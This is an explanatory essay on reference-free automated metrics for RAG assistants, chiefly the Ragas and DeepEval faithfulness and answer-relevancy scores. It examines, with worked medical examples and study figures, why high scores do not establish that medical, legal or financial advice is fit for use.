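# Reference-free automated metrics as evidence of fitness for high-stakes advice

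## Reference-free metrics and the claim of fitness

A reference-free metric is a score that software gives an AI system's answer without comparing it to a correct answer written by an expert. The software uses the question, the answer and sometimes the source text the system drew on. Developers of assistants built on large language models (LLMs) commonly use three such metrics. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's factual claims that pass a check against the source text. Answer relevancy rates how directly the answer addresses the question. Summarization scores combine checks for false content and missing content in a summary.

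Engineers can use reference-free scores to compare two versions of a product. Some developers of medical, legal and financial assistants also present these scores as evidence that the product gives good advice. This is a claim of fitness for use, meaning that the advice is safe and adequate for a stated task, user group and setting. The scores support that claim only under several further assumptions.

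### One question, scored two ways

Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, asked an assistant the kind of question a family doctor might type, such as which tests to consider for an adult with suspected thyroid dysfunction. They had built the assistant on the guidelines of the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE).

An LLM on its own would answer from patterns it learned in training, and might invent a test. The NICE assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it first fetches passages and then writes its answer from them. The researchers cut 300 guidelines into 10,195 passages. When a question arrives, software ranks the passages by how well they match it and gives the best ten, called the context, to the LLM with an instruction to use nothing else. For the thyroid question, the relevant guideline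 recommends measuring thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) alone in adults when the doctor does not suspect pituitary disease. One further hormone test follows if TSH is high, and two follow if it is low.

*AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide from the company Thoughtworks, explains that a RAG system can go wrong in two places. The search may fetch the wrong passages, or the LLM may ignore, misread or go beyond the right ones.

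In reference-based scoring, a clinician first writes or approves a correct answer to the thyroid question. This reference answer would list the TSH test, the follow-up tests, and the guideline's advice to ask about biotin, a supplement that can distort the results. A person or a program then compares the assistant's answer with the reference. If the assistant left out the follow-up tests, the comparison can show the omission because the reference includes them.

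Reference-free scoring does not involve the clinician. To compute faithfulness, developers usually use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score or classify an AI system's output. The judge splits the answer into claims and checks each against the context. For answer relevancy, the software compares the answer with the question. Suppose the assistant had replied only that the doctor should consider measuring TSH. The context supports that claim, so the answer would score a perfect 1.0 for faithfulness, even though a doctor with an abnormal result would need the tests that the answer left out.

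Some reference-free scores use no judge. In *A Tool for Anonymized Clinical Knowledge Retrieval and Speaker Interaction Analysis*, Goswami, Zareei and colleagues (2026) compute six such scores from formulas for text similarity and keyword matching. They call one of the six faithfulness, so readers cannot rely on a score's name to know how it was calculated.

*Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026) shows how much an automatic measure can depend on a reference answer. The researchers collected answers from 28 AI systems to 100 patients' questions about a hospital stay, and medical students rated all 2,800. The researchers then ranked the systems with automatic similarity measures and compared each ranking with the students' ranking, using a correlation that runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order). On whether an answer addressed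 the patient's question, similarity to a clinician's reference answer did fairly well, with the best measure reaching 0.56. When the researchers replaced the clinician's answer with the question plus the essential sentences of the patient's record, the correlation for that same measure turned negative. Similarity to the record did track whether the answer used the evidence, with a best result of 0.55 to 0.66. None of these measures is an LLM judge, so the figures do not transfer directly to faithfulness scores, but they do show that the systems whose answers are closest to the source are not necessarily the ones that best address the patient's question.

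### Why developers do without reference answers

Evaluators use reference-free metrics mostly because they have no reference answers. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare*, a systematic review, notes that such answers usually do not exist for the questions put to medical RAG systems, and that evaluators measure qualities such as faithfulness and relevance instead. Es, James and colleagues (2023) wrote the software library described in *Ragas* for this situation and called its scores "proxies for correctness".

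Experts could write the missing answers or rate the output directly, but *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes expert evaluation as a bottleneck because it is slow and expensive and cannot keep up with the volume of text. The problem is worse in live use, where a patient's question has no answer key and the patient may act on the reply before any clinician could write one. Suppliers also update the underlying models, sometimes without notice, so Badagi and colleagues recommend rerunning tests at least daily, which an LLM judge can do but a panel of consultants cannot.

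### The scores as assurance evidence

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists both faithfulness and answer relevancy in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The faithfulness entry describes the metric as ensuring that the context supports every claim in an answer, but the metric only counts unsupported claims and does not remove them. The entry also classifies the metric under explainability, on the basis that it measures whether an explanation reflects the true factors behind a model's output. That is a different property, also called faithfulness, which the formula in the entry does not measure.

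Anyone can submit a metric to the catalogue. The OECD Secretariat checks submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but the entries carry a disclaimer that the organisation has neither vetted nor endorsed the metrics themselves, so a developer cannot correctly cite a listing as approval.

Banks can buy the same scores as part of a validation package. ValidMind, a software company, sells a platform for model risk management, which is how banks check the models they rely on. Its tests include *Faithfulness*, which a judge scores, and *ResponseRelevancy*. The documentation for *ResponseRelevancy* labels it reference-free and lists a separate test, AnswerCorrectness, for comparison with a reference answer. The company built the platform around SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, according to its entry in the OECD catalogue. The Risk.net article *Do banks still need to validate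 GenAI models?* reports that regulators have since withdrawn that guidance. Before the withdrawal, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were validating generative AI models by default.

Badagi and colleagues use the scores as deployment gates. They call faithfulness the primary quantitative safeguard against hallucination (fabricated content) and would block any system that fails the faithfulness gate. A low score is a reasonable ground for stopping a release, but in their diagnostic table they also take high scores on faithfulness, relevancy and two retrieval metrics to mean that a system is "performing well across all dimensions". Elsewhere they insist on human review in healthcare, law and finance.

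Some published work relies almost entirely on these scores to argue that a system is fit for use. Sha, Sivanesan and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical-Role-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Legal Question Answering*, tested a legal assistant on 30 judgments of India's Supreme Court. Faithfulness ranged from 0.951 to 0.991 and answer relevancy from 0.860 to 0.923. The researchers conclude in the abstract that the evaluation "proves that the framework is very effective" for legal questions, but they acknowledge in the limitations section that every score came from an automated metric and that no legal expert reviewed the answers. Contextual relevancy, the share of the retrieved material that bears on the question, was also a concern, at only 0.376 to 0.443.

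A medical counterpart is *A self-correcting Agentic Graph RAG for clinical decision support in hepatology* (Hu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). Its abstract reports faithfulness of 0.94, answer relevancy of 0.91 and context recall (how much of the needed material the search found) of 0.92, and on that basis presents the system as a potential decision-support tool for liver disease. Specialists reviewed the database of medical facts that the system draws on, but its answers need a separate check.

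### Four steps from score to fitness

To treat a high score as evidence of fitness, a developer has to accept four propositions:

1. The judge measures the property correctly.
2. The property implies a correct and complete answer.
3. The tested questions resemble real ones.
4. Users act well on the answer.

Any of them can be false while the other three hold.

For the thyroid question, Lewis and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Mini as the judge, and it gave the assistant's answer 0.857, the score that six supported claims out of seven would produce. The judge had rejected a correct claim because an indented line in the guideline led it to treat a follow-up test as one for children and young people only. This error lowered the score by a few points, but the opposite error would have counted an unsupported claim as supported.

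Evidence that LLM judges are accurate is often thin. Es and colleagues tested Ragas on questions drawn from 50 Wikipedia pages, having it pick the better of two answers. It agreed with human annotators in 95% of cases for faithfulness and 78% for answer relevance. In the faithfulness test, one answer in each pair came from a model that had not seen the page, so the two were easy to tell apart, and none of the test concerned medicine, law or money. Li and colleagues found 49 studies of LLM judges in healthcare. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the median number of experts in the other 36 was three. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of clinical second opinions, sets a stricter standard, keeping physicians as the primary reference and requiring a judge to be validated against them separately for each criterion.

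Even if the judge is accurate, a faithful answer may still be wrong because the source contains an error or is the wrong one to use. Lewis and colleagues concede that if a NICE guideline contained an error, their assistant would faithfully repeat it. *RAG-Enhanced Open SLMs for Hypertension Management Chatbots* adds another score because faithfulness does not capture conformity with medical guidelines or agreement with clinicians.

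Omission is the harder problem, and the NICE study has the clearest figures on it. Seven clinicians rated the answers of two models to the same 70 questions:

| | O4-Mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.995 | 0.993 |
| Answer relevancy | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| Answers marked unsafe, average per clinician | 3.0 of 70 | 1.0 of 70 |

The automated scores barely differ, yet the clinicians marked three times as many of O4-Mini's answers unsafe. Most of the unsafe answers omitted key details, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. Lewis and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the lack of a completeness metric in Ragas. With 70 questions, the gap between the models could be partly due to chance, but the answers did omit these details, and the faithfulness score could not detect that. Some scoring schemes deliberately exclude omissions. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded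 Reasoning Chains* (2025), which concerns personal-finance advice, instructs the judge not to penalise partial coverage when scoring accuracy.

Test questions tend to be tidier than the ones people ask. *Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot*, on patient education in orthopaedics, used 100 questions that GPT-4o wrote, each based on passages the system had retrieved. Two surgeons reviewed the reference answers. Such questions do little to test the search step, because each one starts from material that the system can find. *Japanese AI Agent System on Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* (2026) used chatbot conversations simulated by three volunteers. Each of the 70 NICE questions needed only one guideline, whereas a patient with two conditions may need several, and the researchers did not test whether the assistant would decline a question that the guidelines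 do not cover.

Fitness also depends on what the reader does with the answer, which a score computed from the question, the answer and the context does not measure. Soni and Demner-Fushman point out that patients are poorly placed to judge whether a medical reply is reliable. Lewis and colleagues expect clinicians to check the cited guideline every time, so any fitness their results support applies only to use with that check. More can go wrong when the same thyroid answer goes to a patient, who may not know that her hair-and-nail supplement contains biotin.

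### Measuring a judge against experts

Testing the first of the four propositions means comparing the judge's verdicts with experts' verdicts, and the result depends heavily on the statistic used. If experts find 5 of 100 answers unsafe and the judge passes all 100, the judge agrees with the experts on 95% of the answers but detects none of the unsafe ones.

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the two verdicts match. Here it is 95%, and the judge has found nothing.

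Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The experts call 95% of answers safe and the judge calls 100% safe, so if they labelled at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.95 × 1.00 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95 of the answers. Their actual agreement is also 0.95. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0. A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement.

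Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, here 0 of 5. The miss rate is the remainder, 100%. Specificity is the share of safe answers that the judge passes, here 95 of 95. A hypothetical second judge flags 4 of the 5 unsafe answers but also wrongly flags 10 safe ones.

| | Passes everything | Flags 14 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 95% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.375 |
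| Sensitivity | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | 100% | 89% |

On raw agreement the useless judge wins. The example is close to life, since 3 unsafe answers in 70 is about 4%.

Many judges return a graded score instead of a verdict, and the developer sets a pass mark. Moving the pass mark trades sensitivity against specificity. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises that trade-off over all possible pass marks. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe answer gets a worse score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the scores rank answers no better than chance, as happens when a judge gives every answer the same score.

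A small average difference between scores, like high raw agreement, can make a judge look more reliable than it is. In the Japanese vaccination study, the researchers measured the mean absolute difference between the judge's marks and those of three experts on 20 single answers and 12 longer conversations, and concluded that the judge was a reliable proxy. The judge's average marks for single answers were between 4.50 and 4.90 out of 5. If nearly every answer deserves a mark near the maximum, a judge that always gave the maximum would also show a small difference.

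Human raters can also agree often simply because one label is common. In Soni and Demner-Fushman's study, medical students agreed with one another 76.5% of the time on whether an answer used the evidence in the patient's record. But 82.6% of all their labels on that criterion were "yes", so much of this agreement would be expected by chance. A multi-rater version of kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.22.

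## Faithfulness: checking an answer against the retrieved text

Ragas and DeepEval are open-source libraries that each compute a score called faithfulness. Both split an answer into claims, check each claim against the retrieved text, and divide the number that pass by the total. They differ in what counts as passing, so the same answer can score 0.6 in one library and 0.9 in the other.

### How Ragas computes the score

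The procedure that Es and colleagues designed takes two prompts and a division. In the first prompt, an LLM receives the question and the answer and turns each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. In the second, it receives the context and the statements. For each statement it writes a brief explanation and then a verdict, yes or no, on whether the context supports it. The score is

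F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that received a yes.

In an example from the Ragas documentation, the context describes Albert Einstein, born 14 March 1879, as a German-born physicist, and the answer is that he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The LLM splits the answer into a statement about the place, which passes, and a statement about the date, which fails, so F = 1/2 = 0.5. The words "born in Germany" do not appear in the context, so the judge has to infer them from "German-born". Ragas allows such inferences, but the judge decides how loose they can be.

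F also depends on how an LLM splits the answer into claims. It might treat "take 5 mg twice a day with food" as one claim or as three (the dose, the frequency and the food). If only the dose is wrong, F is 0 in the first case and 0.67 in the second.

Developers can also replace the LLM in the checking step with a small classifier trained to detect hallucinations, which is cheaper to run. The Ragas faithfulness scores of two products may therefore come from different kinds of model.

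### DeepEval counts what the source does not contradict

DeepEval, a library from the company Confident AI, also has an LLM extract the claims, but its check is weaker. According to its documentation, a claim is truthful if it does not contradict any facts in the retrieved text, so a claim that the text never mentions also passes.

In HexDocs' *Faithfulness Metric*, the documentation for a port of DeepEval, the judge labels each claim "yes" (the context supports it), "no" (the context contradicts it) or "idk" (the context does not mention it). The score is the number of "yes" and "idk" claims divided by the total number of claims.

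Suppose an assistant's answer to a question about a blood-pressure drug contains ten claims. The retrieved passages support six of them. They don't mention three others, about the starting dose, a painkiller to avoid, and alcohol. They contradict the last claim, that the drug is safe for people with kidney disease.

| | Claims | Ragas counts | DeepEval counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 6 | 6 | 6 |
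| Not mentioned | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Contradicted | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With a pass mark of 0.7, the value in DeepEval's sample code, the answer fails under the Ragas rule and passes under DeepEval's. The three claims that the rules score differently are the sort that a language model invents. If the passages contain no starting dose, a made-up dose doesn't contradict them, so DeepEval's rule doesn't penalise it.

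DeepEval has an option, `penalize_ambiguous_claims`, that stops it from counting such claims as faithful. Switching it on would lower the example's score to 0.6, but it is off by default. The default pass mark is 0.5, so an answer can pass even when the passages contradict half of its claims.

Confident AI does not describe the rule consistently. In the FAQ on the same documentation page, it says that a true statement absent from the retrieved text "still counts as unfaithful", which is the Ragas rule. Elsewhere, it says the metric assesses whether answers rely solely on the retrieved context. A hospital or bank that read only those descriptions would take a score of 0.9 to mean that the source supports nine claims in ten, when in the example it supports six.

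Two newer modes change the check again by using a separate model called Jev. In the hybrid mode, an LLM still extracts the claims, but Jev is given one yes/no question about each, and a claim counts as truthful if the probability of "yes" is above 0.65. In the other mode, Jev evaluates the whole answer at once, and the score is a weighted average of its outputs for three questions. The question with the most weight is whether the context supports every claim, which is again closer to Ragas. To interpret a DeepEval score, a reader needs to know the mode and whether the developer switched on the penalty.

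### When the passages cover little or nothing

The two rules differ most when there is no context. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of searching a collection of biomedical abstracts, using 250 questions from an established benchmark. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and judged them through DeepEval. For comparison, it also answered every question without any passages.

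With retrieval, average faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902. Without any passages, it rose to 0.978, the highest figure in the study, while answer relevancy fell from between 0.658 and 0.701 to 0.287. Bal and Puhan call the 0.978 a measurement artefact, because an answer cannot contradict an empty context. Under the Ragas rule, the same answers should score close to zero, because nothing follows from an empty context.

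They interpret the scores with retrieval less carefully. Their prompt told the model to use only the passages, and they take the uniformly high faithfulness scores as a sign that this instruction suppresses hallucination. That conclusion would follow if the judge had required the passages to support each claim. But if the judge only checked for contradictions with the passages, a model that filled its answers with claims from memory could have scored just as well, and no human checked the answers.

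Ragas has the opposite problem when the passages answer only part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a pilot with three-part questions on UK immigration, international education and software. In one scenario, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires, and whether a 70% average is enough. The reference text might cover only two of these. A good answer uses the text for those two and says that the text cannot settle the third.

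Mohammadi labelled a sample of answers by hand and scored 20 of them with Ragas, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. All 20 scored below 1, including five that Mohammadi had judged clean, and no pass mark separated the clean answers from the others. Ragas had counted advice, arithmetic on figures in the text, and sentences such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported.

If any score below 1 counts as a warning, Ragas's results matched Mohammadi's judgments on 15 of the 20 answers, but Ragas flagged all 20, so its kappa is 0. Mohammadi does not consider this a defect in Ragas, which measures whether a response stays within its context, and concludes that such metrics are unsuitable where the context is incomplete and withholding an answer is correct. That situation is common in high-stakes advice. For example, an assistant is right to tell a patient that its sources do not cover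 her combination of drugs, but Ragas may give it a lower score for saying so.

### Agreement with human readers

The original validation of Ragas dates from 2023 and used GPT-3.5, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Its dataset, WikiEval, draws on 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, which were too recent for ChatGPT to have seen in training. ChatGPT wrote a question about each page and answered it using the page.

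The researchers then made a worse alternative for each metric. For faithfulness, they had ChatGPT answer again without the page. For answer relevance, they told it to answer incompletely. For context relevance, which measures how focused the retrieved passage is, they added related but less useful sentences to the passage. Two annotators chose the better item in each pair. Ragas matched their choices in 70% of cases for context relevance, compared with 95% for faithfulness and 78% for answer relevance.

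GPT-3.5 scored 0.54 when asked directly which answer was more faithful, without splitting the answers into claims. Random guessing would have scored 0.50, so splitting helped a great deal with the models of the time.

Still, the faithfulness test was easy, since most of an answer guessed without the page would fail the check. The judge also only had to rank the two answers correctly. A judge that gave 0.6 to a perfectly faithful answer and 0.2 to an invented one would have been counted as correct, although a developer with a pass mark of 0.8 would have rejected both. In real use, there is usually only one answer, and the judge has to find the unfaithful claim in a mostly faithful text.

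Newer judges also do well on this kind of test. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages*, repeated the design with Gemini models and 100 excerpts from Romanian government documents. The Ragas-style check agreed with native speakers on 84% to 96% of faithfulness pairs in Romanian, and on 94% to 98% in an English comparison set. In Romanian, Gemini 3 Pro scored lowest and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro highest, so a newer model is not necessarily a better judge. Gemini also wrote the test answers, and Creanga and Dinu caution that some of the agreement may reflect a preference for its own style.

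In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Ragas metrics for the programming language R, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and ran a harder test. An assistant answered 30 questions about each of three documents. The judge extracted 383 statements from the answers, and the judge and two human annotators gave a verdict on every statement.

| | Anatomy textbook | Policy brief | *Alice in Wonderland* |
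|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 131 | 175 | 77 |
| Judge and humans, raw agreement | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.3% |
| Judge and humans, kappa | 0.257 | −0.010 | 0.303 |
| Two humans, raw agreement | 95.4% | 95.4% | 96.1% |
| Two humans, kappa | 0.604 | 0.615 | 0.749 |

Rehman and colleagues describe the agreement between the judge and humans as very strong. They attribute the low kappas to the rarity of unsupported statements and prefer AC1, a statistic that stays close to raw agreement when one label dominates. AC1 was between 0.885 and 0.926.

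Kappa is sensitive to rare labels, as Rehman and colleagues say, but the two humans faced the same rare labels and reached kappas of 0.6 to 0.75. They also report that the judge and the annotators seldom rejected the same statements, and that on the policy brief their rejections matched no more often than expected by chance. AC1 is a poor guide to this problem, since the judge in the earlier example has an AC1 of about 0.95 even though it passes all 100 answers.

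The study gives little reason to trust the judge on unsupported statements, which are the ones that matter for safety evidence. It also doesn't test how well the judge splits answers into statements, because the annotators rated statements that the judge had already extracted. Rehman and colleagues left out questions that couldn't be answered from their documents, because a refusal contains no factual statements to check, which would make F zero divided by zero. In Mohammadi's pilot, however, Ragas counted refusal sentences as claims and failed them, so how a refusal is scored seems to depend on how the LLM splits the answer.

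A stronger judge may do better. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts and Ragas, with GPT-5.1 as its judge, scored the faithfulness of 50 answers to general-knowledge questions. The experts' scores correlated at 0.96 with each other and at more than 0.77 with the judge's. Two LLMs also compared answers from 12 versions of a RAG system in pairs, and the researchers ranked the versions by the results. That ranking correlated at −0.36 with the one from Ragas. With only 12 versions, the correlation could be negative by chance, and no human produced either ranking. Still, the result casts some doubt on using small differences in faithfulness to choose between versions of a product.

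A judge is hardest to validate on systems that already work well. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) studied a RAG system in commercial use. Three annotators gave 100 answers an average faithfulness score of 4.78 out of 5 and the judge averaged 4.82, but the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.59. As in the Japanese vaccination study, the sample contained few failures on which to test the judge.

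The choice of judge can also change the result completely. For the main part of the pilot, Mohammadi wrote a separate judging prompt instead of using Ragas. The prompt gives a verdict on each part of a question. One verdict marks parts that the assistant answers from the text but with an unsupported claim added. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers with this prompt first, and then Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, scored the same answers. The table gives the share of covered parts that each judge marked as having an unsupported claim added.

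| Model that wrote the answers | Haiku 4.5 as judge | Sonnet 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 41% |
| Haiku 4.5, told to use only the text | 2% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to use only the text | 8% | 19% |

A developer using the weaker judge would have reported that one extra sentence of instruction nearly eliminated added claims in Haiku 4.5's answers. The stronger judge still found an added claim in about one in six covered parts.

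The comparison between the models also changed with the judge. Without the instruction, the share of parts handled correctly was 10 percentage points higher for Haiku 4.5 than for Llama according to the weaker judge (95% interval 1 to 19). According to the stronger judge, it was 2 points lower (−11 to 8), which is no detectable difference.

Many of the claims that remained after the instruction exaggerated the source rather than adding new facts. For example, the text said that many job sites prohibit bots, and the assistant answered with a flat "no". Exaggerations are hard for both judges and people to catch. On 30 parts that Mohammadi labelled without seeing the judges' verdicts, kappa was 0.52 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.61 for Sonnet 5.5. On rereading, Mohammadi attributed some of the disagreements to labelling errors. The pilot is small, its only labeller also wrote the criteria, and both judges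 are from the same company. But exaggeration matters in advice, where the difference between "may qualify" and "qualifies" can decide whether someone pays for a visa application.

### What an accurate score leaves out

Even if the judge made no mistakes, faithfulness would be only loosely related to the quality of the advice. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, tested an assistant for staff questions at the telecoms company Orange. Two employees rated its answers to 96 questions for accuracy, relevance and level of detail, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.85. Four metrics called "faithfulness" or "hallucination", from libraries including Ragas and DeepEval, correlated only weakly with the human ratings. Brabant had expected this because these metrics do not use the reference answer. The sample is small and covers a single system, but the definition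 of faithfulness also gives reason to expect a weak link.

One problem, already noted for the NICE guidelines, is that the source may be wrong. An answer that accurately repeats a withdrawn guideline or a repealed statute scores 1.0. Models seldom protect the user from this. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions that compare medical treatments, together with the clinical trials that answer them, and replaced the real treatment throughout with substitutes including made-up words, unrelated drugs, household objects and poisons. An altered trial might, for example, report the benefits of heroin.

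The nine models that Mo and colleagues tested were more likely to answer that the effect was uncertain when they were not given the doctored trials. When given the trials, the models mostly gave confident answers that agreed with them. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points above its rate for the real treatments. Mo and colleagues did not compute faithfulness scores, but either library would give full marks to an answer that correctly reports the doctored trial.

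A good answer can also score badly. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to answer scientific questions from ten supplied papers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 produced answers closer to the organisers' hidden reference answers than a smaller model did, even though the smaller model had extra software to remove weak passages and unsupported citations. Yet Ragas gave the two large models about 0.55 for faithfulness and the smaller system 0.784.

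Michaels and Johnson conclude that the large models answered mainly from memory. They treat this as a failure, and it is one for an assistant whose users need to check its sources. But a buyer who chose by faithfulness alone would have picked the system whose answers were further from the experts' reference. The size of the gap is uncertain because their judge was a single LLM that they had not calibrated against people.

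The omissions in the NICE study did not lower the score because both |V| and |S| count only claims that the answer contains. Deleting a doubtful claim can raise the score. Asking the judge to look for gaps is not a simple remedy, because judges often miss them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was false or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

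The formula also gives every claim the same weight. If an answer makes 20 claims and one is a dangerous dose, F = 19/20 = 0.95. The same wrong dose in an answer of five claims gives 0.8, so adding harmless facts raises the score without correcting the error. A legal citation that does not support the text also counts as only one claim. Averaging over a test set also hides how the errors are distributed. A mean of 0.95 over 100 answers could come from one unsupported claim in 20 in every answer, or from 95 fully supported answers and five wholly unsupported ones. A deployer would want to respond differently in each case.

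Some developers report dangerous errors separately. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) describes a tool for biomedical answers that reports the share of claims the evidence supports and the share it contradicts. For the blood-pressure answer, these would be 0.6 and 0.1, which together are more informative than either 0.6 or 0.9 alone. The tool also reports the share of safety-critical claims it judges contradicted, counting only those it can match to a database of medical facts. The paper lists claims linking a drug to a disease or a side effect as safety-critical, but not claims about dose.

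## Answer relevancy: checking an answer against the question

An accurate summary of the wrong guideline can score 1.0 for faithfulness. Answer relevancy is meant to catch that failure by comparing the answer with the question. It does not use the retrieved text or measure whether the answer is true. Ragas and DeepEval both offer the metric but again compute it differently.

### Ragas works backwards from the answer

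The method that Es and colleagues designed assumes that if an answer addresses a question, a reader could guess the question from the answer alone. The library's documentation page, Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, sets out the procedure:

1. An LLM receives the answer, without the question, and writes three questions that it could be answering. Developers can change the number.
2. An embedding model turns the real question and each generated question into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions.
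3. The software calculates the cosine similarity between the real question and each generated one, and averages the results.

For two embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Embeddings often have more than a thousand numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

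In the documentation's example, the question is when the first Super Bowl took place, and the answer gives the correct date, 15 January 1967. The score is 0.917, so even a short, direct answer can fall below 1. If the answer had given 1976 instead, an LLM would probably have written the same questions from it, and the score would hardly have changed.

The answer relevancy score is an average similarity, so the NICE assistant's 0.86 does not mean that 86% of its answers were relevant. The score also depends on the embedding model, since some models give even unrelated sentences a fairly high similarity.

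According to the documentation, the metric penalises incomplete answers. In its example, the question asks where France is and what its capital is. If the answer gives only the location, the LLM writes questions only about the location, and these are less similar to the original question. This works because the missing part is in the question itself. In the thyroid example, if an answer recommends only the TSH test, the LLM writes a question about which test to consider, which is close to what the doctor asked. The missing follow-up tests barely affect the score. The OECD catalogue describes the metric as rewarding answers that "directly and completely address the question", which a buyer could mistake for a check on clinical completeness.

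### The rule for evasive answers

Ragas also has a rule for evasive answers that its documentation page omits. According to Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*, a guide from a company that sells evaluation software, Ragas sets the score of a noncommittal answer to 0. GeneNetwork's *Answer Relevancy*, a page from a genetics software project, reproduces what appears to be the Ragas prompt. The prompt instructs the LLM to write a question and to mark the answer as noncommittal if it is "evasive, vague, or ambiguous", with "I don't know" as an example.

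AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy* describes a copy of the Ragas logic in which the score becomes 0 only if the LLM marks the answer as noncommittal every time it generates a question. If the LLM does so only two times out of three, the answer keeps its ordinary similarity score. The score of a cautious answer could therefore vary between 0 and perhaps 0.8 from one run to the next. Other versions may apply the rule differently, so anyone interpreting a Ragas relevancy score needs to know the version and how many answers the rule set to 0.

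### DeepEval counts relevant statements

DeepEval's *Answer Relevancy* describes a method closer to the one behind the library's faithfulness score. An LLM extracts the statements in the answer and classifies each as relevant or irrelevant to the question. The score is the fraction of statements classified as relevant, and the default pass mark is 0.5.

This formula cannot detect when an answer omits part of what was asked. The half-answer about France contains one statement, which is relevant, so it scores 1/1 = 1.0. According to DeepEval's FAQ, preamble, caveats and tangents lower the score even when the core answer is correct, and a high score does not mean an answer is factually correct.

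### Opposite answers can score the same

Suppose a patient asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. The table shows how the two libraries would probably score three replies.

| Reply | Question an LLM might write from it | Ragas | DeepEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin." | Is it safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin? | High | 1.0 |
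| "No, taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises your risk of bleeding." | Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin? | High | 1.0 |
| "I'd need to know more. Have you had a stomach ulcer, and what else do you take? Please ask your pharmacist first." | What should I do before taking a new medicine? | Low, or 0 if flagged as noncommittal | Depends on whether the judge counts the referral as relevant |

Ragas scores the "yes" and the "no" alike because turning an answer into a question leaves out the yes or no. Both replies produce questions about whether the two drugs can be taken together. The correct reply might score slightly lower if the LLM writes a question about bleeding, which the patient did not ask about. DeepEval also scores the replies alike, because both consist entirely of relevant statements.

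A pharmacist would probably prefer the plain "no" to the referral, which is less informative. But the referral is far safer than the false reassurance, and Ragas is likely to rank the referral below the other two answers.

### Why careful advice can score badly

For some questions, asking for more information is the only correct response. The right dose of warfarin depends on a recent blood test, so if a patient asks how much to take tonight, the assistant should ask for the result or send the patient to the clinic. An LLM that reads only the clarifying question might not guess that the patient had asked about a dose, but it would easily guess this if the assistant had invented a dose of 5 mg.

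Unrequested warnings can also lower the score. A good pharmacist might answer "no" to the ibuprofen question, suggest paracetamol for the pain, explain that black stools can be a sign of bleeding, and advise telling every doctor about the warfarin. If DeepEval's judge counted only the "no" and the paracetamol as relevant, the score would be 2/4 = 0.5, which is below the 0.7 pass mark in DeepEval's sample code. The false "yes" passes with 1.0. The thyroid guideline's advice to ask about biotin could lower an answer's score in the same way, because the doctor asked only which tests to consider.

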